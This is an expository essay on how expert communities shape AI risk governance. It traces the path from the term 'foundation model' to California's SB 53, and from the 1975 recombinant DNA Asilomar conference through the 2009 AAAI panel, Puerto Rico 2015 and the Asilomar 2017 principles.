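# Communities of practice and the formation of shared governance frameworks for AI risk

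## What a community of practice is and how experts shape policy

The governance of AI risk consists of the laws, company policies, standards and international commitments meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Specialists often work out its vocabulary, and sometimes its rules, before any government takes them up. Social scientists have two terms for the groups that do this. A *community of practice* is a set of people who do related work, keep in contact and build up shared methods, vocabulary and standards. An *epistemic community* is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of evidence and a policy aim. Both concepts help explain *convergence*, the process by which separate groups come to describe a risk, or propose to govern it, in similar ways. They also help explain the origins of *governance frameworks*, which are sets of rules, commitments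 or procedures, binding or voluntary, for managing a risk.

### From a name to a law

In 2021 researchers at Stanford University wanted a name for a kind of AI model that had become the common base of many products. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, describe how the group chose one. "Large language model" was too narrow, since some of these models work with images or proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after the first round of training. The group considered names such as "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", argued for several weeks, and held a tournament in which everyone at the new research centre had a say. The winner was "foundation model", meaning a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks.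 The name also implies that these models are unfinished and that a shaky one endangers whatever is built on it. Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported a suspicion that the phrase gave large language models a clean slate, or more credit than they deserved.

Four years later the term appeared in a statute. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier models", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The drafters could use a term that researchers had already adopted for their own purposes. That alone does not prove that the Stanford group influenced the law, and much of the subject concerns how to prove such influence.

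Three other terms recur in AI policy. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The computing threshold in California's act is one attempt to define this group. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The phrase appears in the act's list of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

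### Communities of practice

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger drew the idea of a community of practice from studies of apprenticeship. In *Situated Learning* (1991), excerpted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they argued that people master a craft by joining those who already practise it. A newcomer begins at the edge of the group and moves toward full participation, a process they called "legitimate peripheral participation". Along the way, the newcomer picks up skills as well as the group's sense of how to behave and what matters.

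Wenger's 1998 book put the community itself at the centre. Such groups are everywhere, Wenger writes in the *Prologue*; most have no name and issue no membership cards, yet people have a fairly good idea of who belongs and who belongs only at the margin. The Systems Thinker's *Communities of Practice*, an article by Wenger on the same theme, gives three dimensions along which a community of practice defines itself:

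- *joint enterprise*, or what the community is about, as its members understand it and keep renegotiating it;
- *mutual engagement*, the working relationships that bind the members together;
- *shared repertoire*, the routines, artefacts, vocabulary and styles that they have built up over time.

A community of practice differs from a team, which exists for a task and ends with it, and from a network, which may be only a set of relationships. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities might work for rival companies, a government institute and a university, and still form one community of practice if they exchange test designs and hold each other to the same standard for a sound test.

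Wenger also warned that a community's expertise can become insular. Radically new insights often arise at the community's boundary, where members deal with outsiders, and some people specialise in working there. A *broker* is a person or organisation that links groups that otherwise have little contact. Brokers matter a good deal when a small group proposes rules for everyone else.

### Epistemic communities

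Lave and Wenger's account does not require members of a community of practice to want a law, but the concept of an epistemic community, from international relations, does. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share four things: normative beliefs, which give them a reason to act; causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which actions lead to which results; notions of validity, which are their own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge; and a policy enterprise, which is a set of practices they direct at the problem, presumably because they believe this will improve human welfare.

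Haas counts a group as an epistemic community only if it has the whole combination of features. Economists share methods but not a programme, so he counts them as a profession, while a subgroup such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community. In disputes over whaling, he separates the whale biologists from the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. By his demanding test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not.

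The Stanford centre was a community of practice in Wenger's sense, but it lacked the shared account of a danger, with a policy to match, that would have made it an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its members had a common subject, met and argued about it, and produced a vocabulary. They also thought that developers ought to change some of their practices, but Bommasani and Liang describe colleagues from different disciplines, many of them sceptical about aspects of foundation models and some pursuing research at odds with the whole approach. By contrast, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that the AI safety community had formed an epistemic community.

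Scholars disagree about whether to separate epistemic communities from communities of practice. Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot proposed treating the first as one kind of the second. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that people can share a practice without being aware of it and without a common motive or policy goal, so merging the concepts would obscure the actors and what they want. Cross's main hypothesis, left for later research to test, is that cohesive groups of experts persuade better than divided ones. Cross measures cohesion by how a group selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture. Much of this list resembles Wenger's account of communities of practice. It seems sensible to keep both terms and to expect that the daily habits of a community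 of practice can, over years, make an epistemic community more effective.

### From technical concern to policy framing

Experts may have the most influence before anyone drafts a rule, when officials are still deciding what kind of problem they have. Experts can shape that decision by *framing* the problem, which means describing it in a way that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. For example, governments once did not speak of services as trade, and they regarded opening their service markets as risky. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, whose study Cross summarises, argued that a community of specialists persuaded governments to bring services into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Once officials accept that something is trade, trade negotiators become responsible for it and liberalisation becomes an obvious remedy.

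A technical concern about AI becomes a policy framing in four steps, as the Californian act shows. First, researchers name something, here the foundation model. Second, someone frames it as a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the act's "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could, among other things, help to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or do damage worth $1 billion or more. Third, lawmakers assign responsibility for the risk, here to the developers of frontier models, and above all to those with annual revenues over $500 million. Fourth, they choose a remedy, here mostly disclosure, along with a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents to the state's emergency services office.

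Groups disagree about both the threats that AI policy should address and the remedies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation and overregulation as the threats, and wants to let entrepreneurs build. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harm to marginalised communities, and is willing to refuse a harmful system outright even if engineers could make it work. The comparison shows how closely each camp's remedy is tied to its diagnosis, but it cannot establish that any government acted on these views.

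*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that psychological vocabulary affected which remedies Microsoft could see when Bing Chat needed a governance response in 2023. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual analysis that uses Bing as an illustration. Showing that different words would have led Microsoft to a different fix would require internal records or interviews.

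### When experts persuade

The political scientist Anthony Zito summarised the findings of earlier studies, and Cross sorted them into five groups of conditions under which epistemic communities tend to persuade. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied these conditions to campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019.

| Condition | Experts persuade more easily when | Belfield's reading of the AI community |
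|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is new or complex and politically salient, or officials are unhappy with past policy | Favourable: AI's social and military effects were new, complex and salient |
| Political opportunity | they can reach the top decision-makers and anticipate what other actors will do | Favourable: researchers had access to company and government leaders, and foresaw national positions in talks on autonomous weapons |
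| Phase of the policy process | they shape the early terms of debate, or work at a technocratic stage | Favourable: activism in 2015 helped to set the terms of debate on safe and beneficial AI |
| Coalition building | rival networks are less cohesive, and the experts share norms and status | Fairly favourable, with doubts about military AI |
| Policy field coherence | respected numbers exist, the issue is not purely social, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Mixed: data existed on bias and error rates, but not on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons |

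Belfield expected most of these advantages to last, but thought the opportunity for influence might shrink, though not disappear, as the subject became less novel and more political and the terms of debate became harder to change. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a later workshop report, matches the fifth condition fairly well. It attributes the AI safety community's influence on governments to quantitative evaluations and to proposals that fit into existing regulation. These are the impressions of observers looking back on a success, and hindsight can make every condition that was present seem necessary.

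The application seems weakest on the fourth condition. Belfield's "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and staff of non-profits, and the list of its achievements covers both the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. People in such a broad group may agree that AI deserves serious ethical attention but disagree about which harms to prioritise. Cross would also dispute how much the first condition explains, arguing that uncertainty gives experts an opening but that more uncertainty does not reliably bring them more influence.

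### The interest-based explanation

In a simpler account, expertise changes very little, because states and firms first decide what they want for reasons of power, money or votes, and then turn to experts who agree with them.

Haas conceded that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to justify waiting. If the policy fails, they can share the blame with the experts. He also accepted, from John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, that experts had been able to agree only in areas away from the centre of politics.

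Cross also reviews stronger criticisms. David Toke and Ronald Krebs complained that scholars take experts' access to power for granted. Krebs added that experts may be advancing their own careers or reflecting their countries' strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts cannot avoid political activism and end up relying on bargaining, as other political actors do. The AI community is more open to this criticism than most, since almost all its members are employees, as Belfield points out, and many work for the companies whose conduct is at issue.

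The disagreement is about whether a government's interests exist before experts advise it. Haas thought that often they do not. A government that does not understand a technology cannot easily tell where its interest lies, and the experts who explain the technology help to define that interest. Experts whom a leader consults only for show may also move policy in a direction the leader did not intend. If Haas is right, showing that a government adopted a policy because it served its interests does not refute expert influence, since experts helped to define those interests. However, this argument makes expert influence compatible with almost any outcome.

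California's act, SB 53, fits both accounts. In the 2024 session Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes SB 53 as an effort to implement the report's recommendations, and calls it much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". The experts may have written the template for the law, or the governor may have already ruled out anything stricter and the experts supplied a version he could sign.

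### Evidence that would separate them

Haas recommended a slow procedure for testing a community's influence. The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews, and traces what they did. The next steps are harder. The researcher must work out which outcomes the community's influence ruled out, and compare places and periods in which it was active with those in which it was not. In practice, four kinds of evidence are the most useful for AI.

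Reused wording is the easiest sign of expert influence to find. When a rule repeats a distinctive definition from earlier expert work, its drafters probably read that work or someone who had read it. But a shared term is weak evidence of convergence until someone has checked that the definitions match. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. All 13 referred to "risk management" but defined it inconsistently.

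Haas expected epistemic communities to entrench their views by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats. An official who helped write a proposal is well placed to promote it within government. However, the appointment alone is not evidence that the expert changed the minister's mind, since the minister may have hired them because the two already agreed.

Timing can help distinguish persuasion from justification. Experts are more likely to have persuaded an adopter if they published a proposal before the adopter had shown any wish for it. Advice that came after the decision probably served to justify it. Even so, a single shock, such as the release of a startling new model, can lead experts and officials to change their positions in the same month without either having persuaded the other.

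The strongest evidence that expert arguments shape policy comes from firms and states that act against their own interests. When a firm accepts a costly rule, or a state abandons a position it has long defended, self-interest can explain the decision only if there was some hidden benefit. Some governments, for example, gave up a settled preference for trade protection in services. Evidence from Google is harder to interpret. In April 2018 some 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield explains such episodes partly by the bargaining power of AI specialists, who were scarce and expensive. Google acted against a commercial interest, but fear of losing staff could explain its decision as well as any argument could. A company that promises to do what it already does provides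 no evidence for either explanation.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare a conference with a company policy, or a scientific panel with an open letter.

1. *Who was admitted, and by whom?* Communities of practice rarely keep a roster, and Haas observed that professional credentials keep other groups out of a policy debate. Whoever draws up the invitation list may have chosen the framing before anyone speaks.
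2. *How did the participants settle disagreement?* The Stanford group held a tournament. Others vote, defer to an organiser or drop the disputed sentence, while an evidence synthesis can report a dispute without seeking new agreement.
3. *What text or practice came out?* It may be a statement, a definition or a set of principles. It may also be a way of testing models that spreads from one laboratory to another with no agreed document behind it.
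4. *Who adopted it, and did behaviour change?* A signature is easy to count. A change in behaviour means that a developer delayed a release, paid for a safeguard or opened its models to outside testers when it would otherwise not have done so, and to establish that one has to know what it was doing before.

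## From recombinant DNA to AI: the Asilomar meetings and Puerto Rico, 1975 to 2017

In February 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine the genes of different species. A US government committee adopted the rules the next day. AI researchers who wanted their field to take responsibility for its risks have often looked to this meeting as a model. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, met at Asilomar in 2009. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico in January 2015 and to Asilomar in January 2017. These three AI meetings are more closely related to each other than to the 1975 meeting, since several of the same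 people organised or attended them.

### The pause in genetic research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about a plan to put genes from a virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the course's instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and how Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. The pause was still a private decision in one laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, drew on tapes of the later conference and interviews with participants. *Asilomar,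 Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) adds that Mertz already had misgivings about genetic engineering and told Berg she would drop the project.

The technique became much easier in 1972, when researchers found that a certain enzyme cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. At a small research meeting in June 1973, Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had discovered the enzyme, described what it could do. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and also voted to publish their request.

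The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for one day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their report, published that July, made four recommendations. Scientists worldwide should voluntarily defer experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself. They should think carefully before linking animal DNA to bacterial or viral DNA. The director of the NIH should appoint a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines. The scientists involved should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

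Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked the restrictions and how the group had announced them. Berg was hardly a neutral witness. Still, these were ambitious people in a highly competitive field, and they gave up experiments they badly wanted to do. That is fairly good evidence that they believed their own warnings, though the moratorium lasted only about seven months.

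### How the biologists reached agreement

Berg collected suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Scientists qualified if they were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, or knew something useful about its hazards. The organisers did not seek official representatives of governments or agencies. Journalists could attend everything if they published nothing until the conference ended.

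Three working groups brought draft recommendations, one on bacterial plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange), one on animal viruses and one on the DNA of higher organisms. The participants disagreed sharply about them. James Watson had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted to end it without the plasmid group's proposed detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the recommendations would become legislation. In the virus group, Andrew Lewis of the NIH alone wrote a minority report, asking for stricter conditions than the others did.

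On the third evening of the conference, lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson thinks this prospect made the participants more determined to finish the job themselves. The organising committee stayed up that night to write a provisional statement.

Berg had until noon the next day to get the statement approved. He wanted to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked for a reaction to one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the new technique, protested that he could not support something without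 seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson.

The participants left the final wording to the organisers, who revised the statement to reflect the votes and later comments. The organisers also removed one section of the overnight draft, because the conference had not discussed it and it suited mainly American institutions. In its place they gave the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. The text that became famous therefore differs slightly from the one the participants approved.

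### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) bases its recommendations on two principles. Scientists should make containment an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that estimates of the risk would at first be difficult and intuitive, but they still defined four levels of containment.

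| Level | Kind of experiment | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but probably no more dangerous or harder to treat than before | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
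| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside; hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The result could cause severe disease or disruption | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

The most original part of the scheme was the use of host cells and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry new DNA into those cells) as safety barriers. Brenner led a session on bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm, and a group of specialists worked late into the night on designing one.

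Moving DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the minimal level of containment. Cloning DNA from a mammal needed the moderate level and a weakened host, because such DNA might contain unknown viruses able to infect people. The organisers ruled out a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and any that used more than ten litres of a culture able to make a harmful product. They wanted the rules to start stricter and change as knowledge improved. The capability thresholds in later AI frameworks follow the same logic.

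### From conference statement to federal guidelines

On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's later recollection that the Asilomar rules formed the basis of those guidelines. The committee also used the plasmid group's long report as a template. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and Fredrickson still found elements of the original agreement in the 1990 guidelines.

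The speed was due in large part to preparation. Berg's group had asked for this committee in its report of July 1974, so a body with the authority to act was already in place when the conference ended. The NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could impose conditions on laboratories without a new law.

Britain had produced its own guidelines, so European governments had a choice of models. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization's scientific advisers compared the American and British systems in 1976 and left each country to pick one, while a European Science Foundation committee recommended the British rules. The principle of containment spread more widely than any one set of rules.

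Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. By then Boyer, a professor there, had co-founded the company Genentech, and commercial rivalry had given scientists a strong reason to disregard the rules.

### What the 1975 conference left out

The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists. The signatories wanted the moratorium to last until the public had a part in the decision, and doubted that molecular biologists alone could regulate the work wisely. Copies circulated on the third morning, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, one of those who voted against the statement, later regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view.

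The agenda was also narrow, leaving out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes and the environmental effects of modified crops. Berg answers that the safety of the planned experiments was urgent, whereas these issues lay far in the future and others could deal with them as they arose.

This is a reasonable defence for gene therapy and crops, but a weaker one for weapons and money. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons programme, and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg knew of it before the conference. Cobb believes that if the filing had become public, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

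A harsher criticism is that the biologists acted to keep outsiders from regulating them. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) draws on earlier historical work to argue that they did this by turning a moral and political question into a technical one, which only they could credibly discuss. It says technology companies now do the same with AI ethics. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's real legacy is self-regulation by scientists, which protected their autonomy for a time but bred distrust in the long run.

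The evidence for self-interest is strong. Lederberg's fear of legislation and the effect of the lawyers' evening session are both consistent with it, and Berg himself writes that the participants did not want to leave the rules for others to set. Yet the rules were inconvenient and expensive, and a self-interested group can still write useful ones. The critics seem most clearly right about trust. Berg maintains that the scientists gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. But Fredrickson, who had to deal with the consequences, describes about five years of hearings, town meetings, draft bills and attempted injunctions before the dispute died down, though Congress never passed a restrictive law.

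It is also hard to know how much harm the rules prevented. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Asilomar as proof that risky research can proceed under careful controls without a single documented public health incident. But by 2004 Berg thought that the scientists who had seen no danger in these experiments were right. If so, the good safety record owes more to the organisms than to the rules. Asilomar is a much clearer example of experts writing a government's policy than of experts averting a disaster.

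### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They were established researchers, and none of the futurists whose forecasts the panel was to examine were among them. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the participants met at Asilomar in February 2009.

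The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the conclusions of the panel's three subgroups. The subgroup on pace, concerns and control reviewed popular hopes and fears about AI, including the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then do the same. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges looked at privacy, the handover of tasks between people and machines, and malicious software that might learn about its victims. The subgroup on ethical and legal issues considered who is liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and how people respond to machines that imitate emotion.

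The panel was sceptical overall about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. But they agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

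Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because it was a pleasant place to think and partly for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' belief in the social responsibility of scientists, and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the 1975 one. Otherwise, they thought the comparison was misleading. The biologists had suddenly gained the ability to alter genes and met during a moratorium. AI had progressed fairly steadily, and its researchers were openly disappointed by the pace. The sense of urgency came mainly from people outside the field, who were reading and watching stories about the singularity.

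These differences help explain why the panel had so little effect on policy. It had no experiment to stop and no agency waiting for its advice, and a group of sceptics who chose their own members could hardly have produced a call for restrictions. The study did have one lasting result. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces to it the long-term programme he established at Stanford, in which a new panel assesses AI every five years. The programme's topics include loss of control. Horvitz wanted scholars to address such anxieties even if they proved unwarranted, but he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more than the concerns some had voiced.

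### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The next meeting brought the sceptics together with the people they had doubted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of 11. It included both chairs of the AAAI panel, the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. Horvitz was still at Microsoft, so five of the 11 worked for companies that were building AI. The institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided funding.

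About 80 people came to the Puerto Rico meeting. The group photograph shows at least five members of the 2009 panel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Economists, lawyers, investors and philanthropists also attended, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). The organisers kept out the press and applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Historians know who voted against the 1975 Asilomar statement because reporters watched the scientists quarrel and wrote about it, but no comparable record exists for the Puerto Rico meeting.

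The programme covered the economy, the path to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and the law, with free time on the beach for smaller discussions. The session on the intelligence explosion, subtitled "science or fiction?", took up a whole Sunday afternoon, six years after a panel had dismissed the subject. Its speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for that session, Selman recalls that in 2009 AI researchers saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside alarmist. By 2015 a good fraction of them thought that progress was accelerating dramatically. The main reason, according to Selman, was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing methods for reasoning and planning that assumed something else would supply perception, and now those methods had real input to work on. Deep learning,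 which trains large artificial neural networks on a great deal of data, had succeeded with ideas from the 1980s once computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Few had predicted this, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field.

The researchers changed their minds largely because of what happened in their own laboratories. The outsiders' arguments had been available in 2009 and had not convinced them. This is one researcher's impression, and he offered no survey to support it, but he is a useful witness because he had chaired the sceptical panel.

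Selman wrote that there was agreement about the trend but no consensus on what to do. In 1975, recombinant DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment had reduced it. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could not easily restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, because these also had ordinary uses. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving limits on their behaviour or by having separate AI modules monitor them.

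### The open letter and the grants

The participants settled on more research, a remedy that nearly all of them could accept. Conn (2015), in the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, reports that by the end of the meeting essentially everyone had signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of others signed later. The letter endorsed a longer document on research priorities, which Conn calls the key product of the conference.

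The priorities covered computer science, law, ethics and economics. The institute's subsequent call for proposals divided the computer science into four areas: verification (proving that a system has the properties its designers specified), validity (making sure that those properties do not lead to unwanted behaviour), security against manipulation, and human control of a system once it is running. The 2009 panel had already recommended verification. People could support this research whether they thought a superintelligence likely or absurd, and the letter did not require them to agree on that.

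That breadth makes the signatures hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that sent staff to the conference, observed that loss of control was only one of many issues in the priorities document, and was uncertain how far the signatories meant to support research on it. Open Philanthropy saw grounds for concern either way. If the signatories did mean to support that research, the danger deserved more attention, and if they had signed without thinking about it, well-placed experts were neglecting an important question. Because this argument applies in both cases, it cannot treat the signatures as evidence of what the signatories believed.

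At the end of the conference Musk announced a gift of $10 million for a research programme. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Musk had limited his contribution to this round to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 when it saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The winners included three projects on inferring human preferences from behaviour, a study of how AI systems could explain their decisions, work on keeping weapons under human control and a new policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

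The money gave Open Philanthropy a say in what counted as good safety research. Its adviser Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than the institute's estimate had implied, and it reported that some applicants had found the rules confusing. It was also concerned that pressure to keep budgets small may have driven away leading groups, and that deep learning, the technique behind the change of opinion, was somewhat under-represented.

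Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. By the institute's own count, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, had issued a call for proposals with some language similar to the institute's. Open Philanthropy could partly explain the similarity. An NSF programme director had contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor on the Puerto Rico organising committee, partly because of the open letter, and Russell had argued for the wording. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any role.

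This is the best evidence that the Puerto Rico meeting influenced a government body. It includes a named official, a named expert and reused language, though the meeting affected what researchers could apply to study, not how companies built AI. Open Philanthropy suspected a connection between the meeting and a military research programme on explainable AI but had no information to support one.

Open Philanthropy concluded in its review that its effect on the totals was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead without its contribution. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, and it judged that six of those had gone fairly well. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups who would probably have done similar work anyway because they belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the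 most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some academics describe the research they already do as safety research in order to win funding. Papers and workshops cannot resolve that worry, because relabelled research produces them too.

The review relies on the judgments of Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. Given those ties, the review's scepticism carries some weight.

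### Asilomar 2017 and the 90% rule

Some of the people at Puerto Rico later looked more closely at the biologists' example. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the 1975 conference as a precedent for AI. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that Grace found several parallels, such as the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large conference, this time at Asilomar. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls it a sequel to Puerto Rico, and all three of the centre's founders gave talks or sat on panels.

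This time the organisers wanted a statement of principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they wrote it.

1. The organisers read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how society should manage it.
2. They looked for overlap and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who would attend, and revised the draft heavily in response.
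4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it.

The final list had twenty-three principles, grouped under research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Their subjects include privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the control of systems that can improve themselves.

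The 2017 procedure was more systematic than the show of hands in 1975, and it gave participants several chances to change the text. The biologists had voted on a whole statement, but the 2017 survey counted support for each principle separately, so it did not show how many people accepted the whole list.

Suppose each principle had exactly 90% support, the lowest the rule allowed. If people's objections to different principles were independent, the share who accepted all 23 would be 0.9 to the power 23, or about 9%. If a different tenth of the participants objected to each of ten principles, everyone would have rejected at least one. If the same tenth rejected every principle, the other 90% would have accepted the full list.

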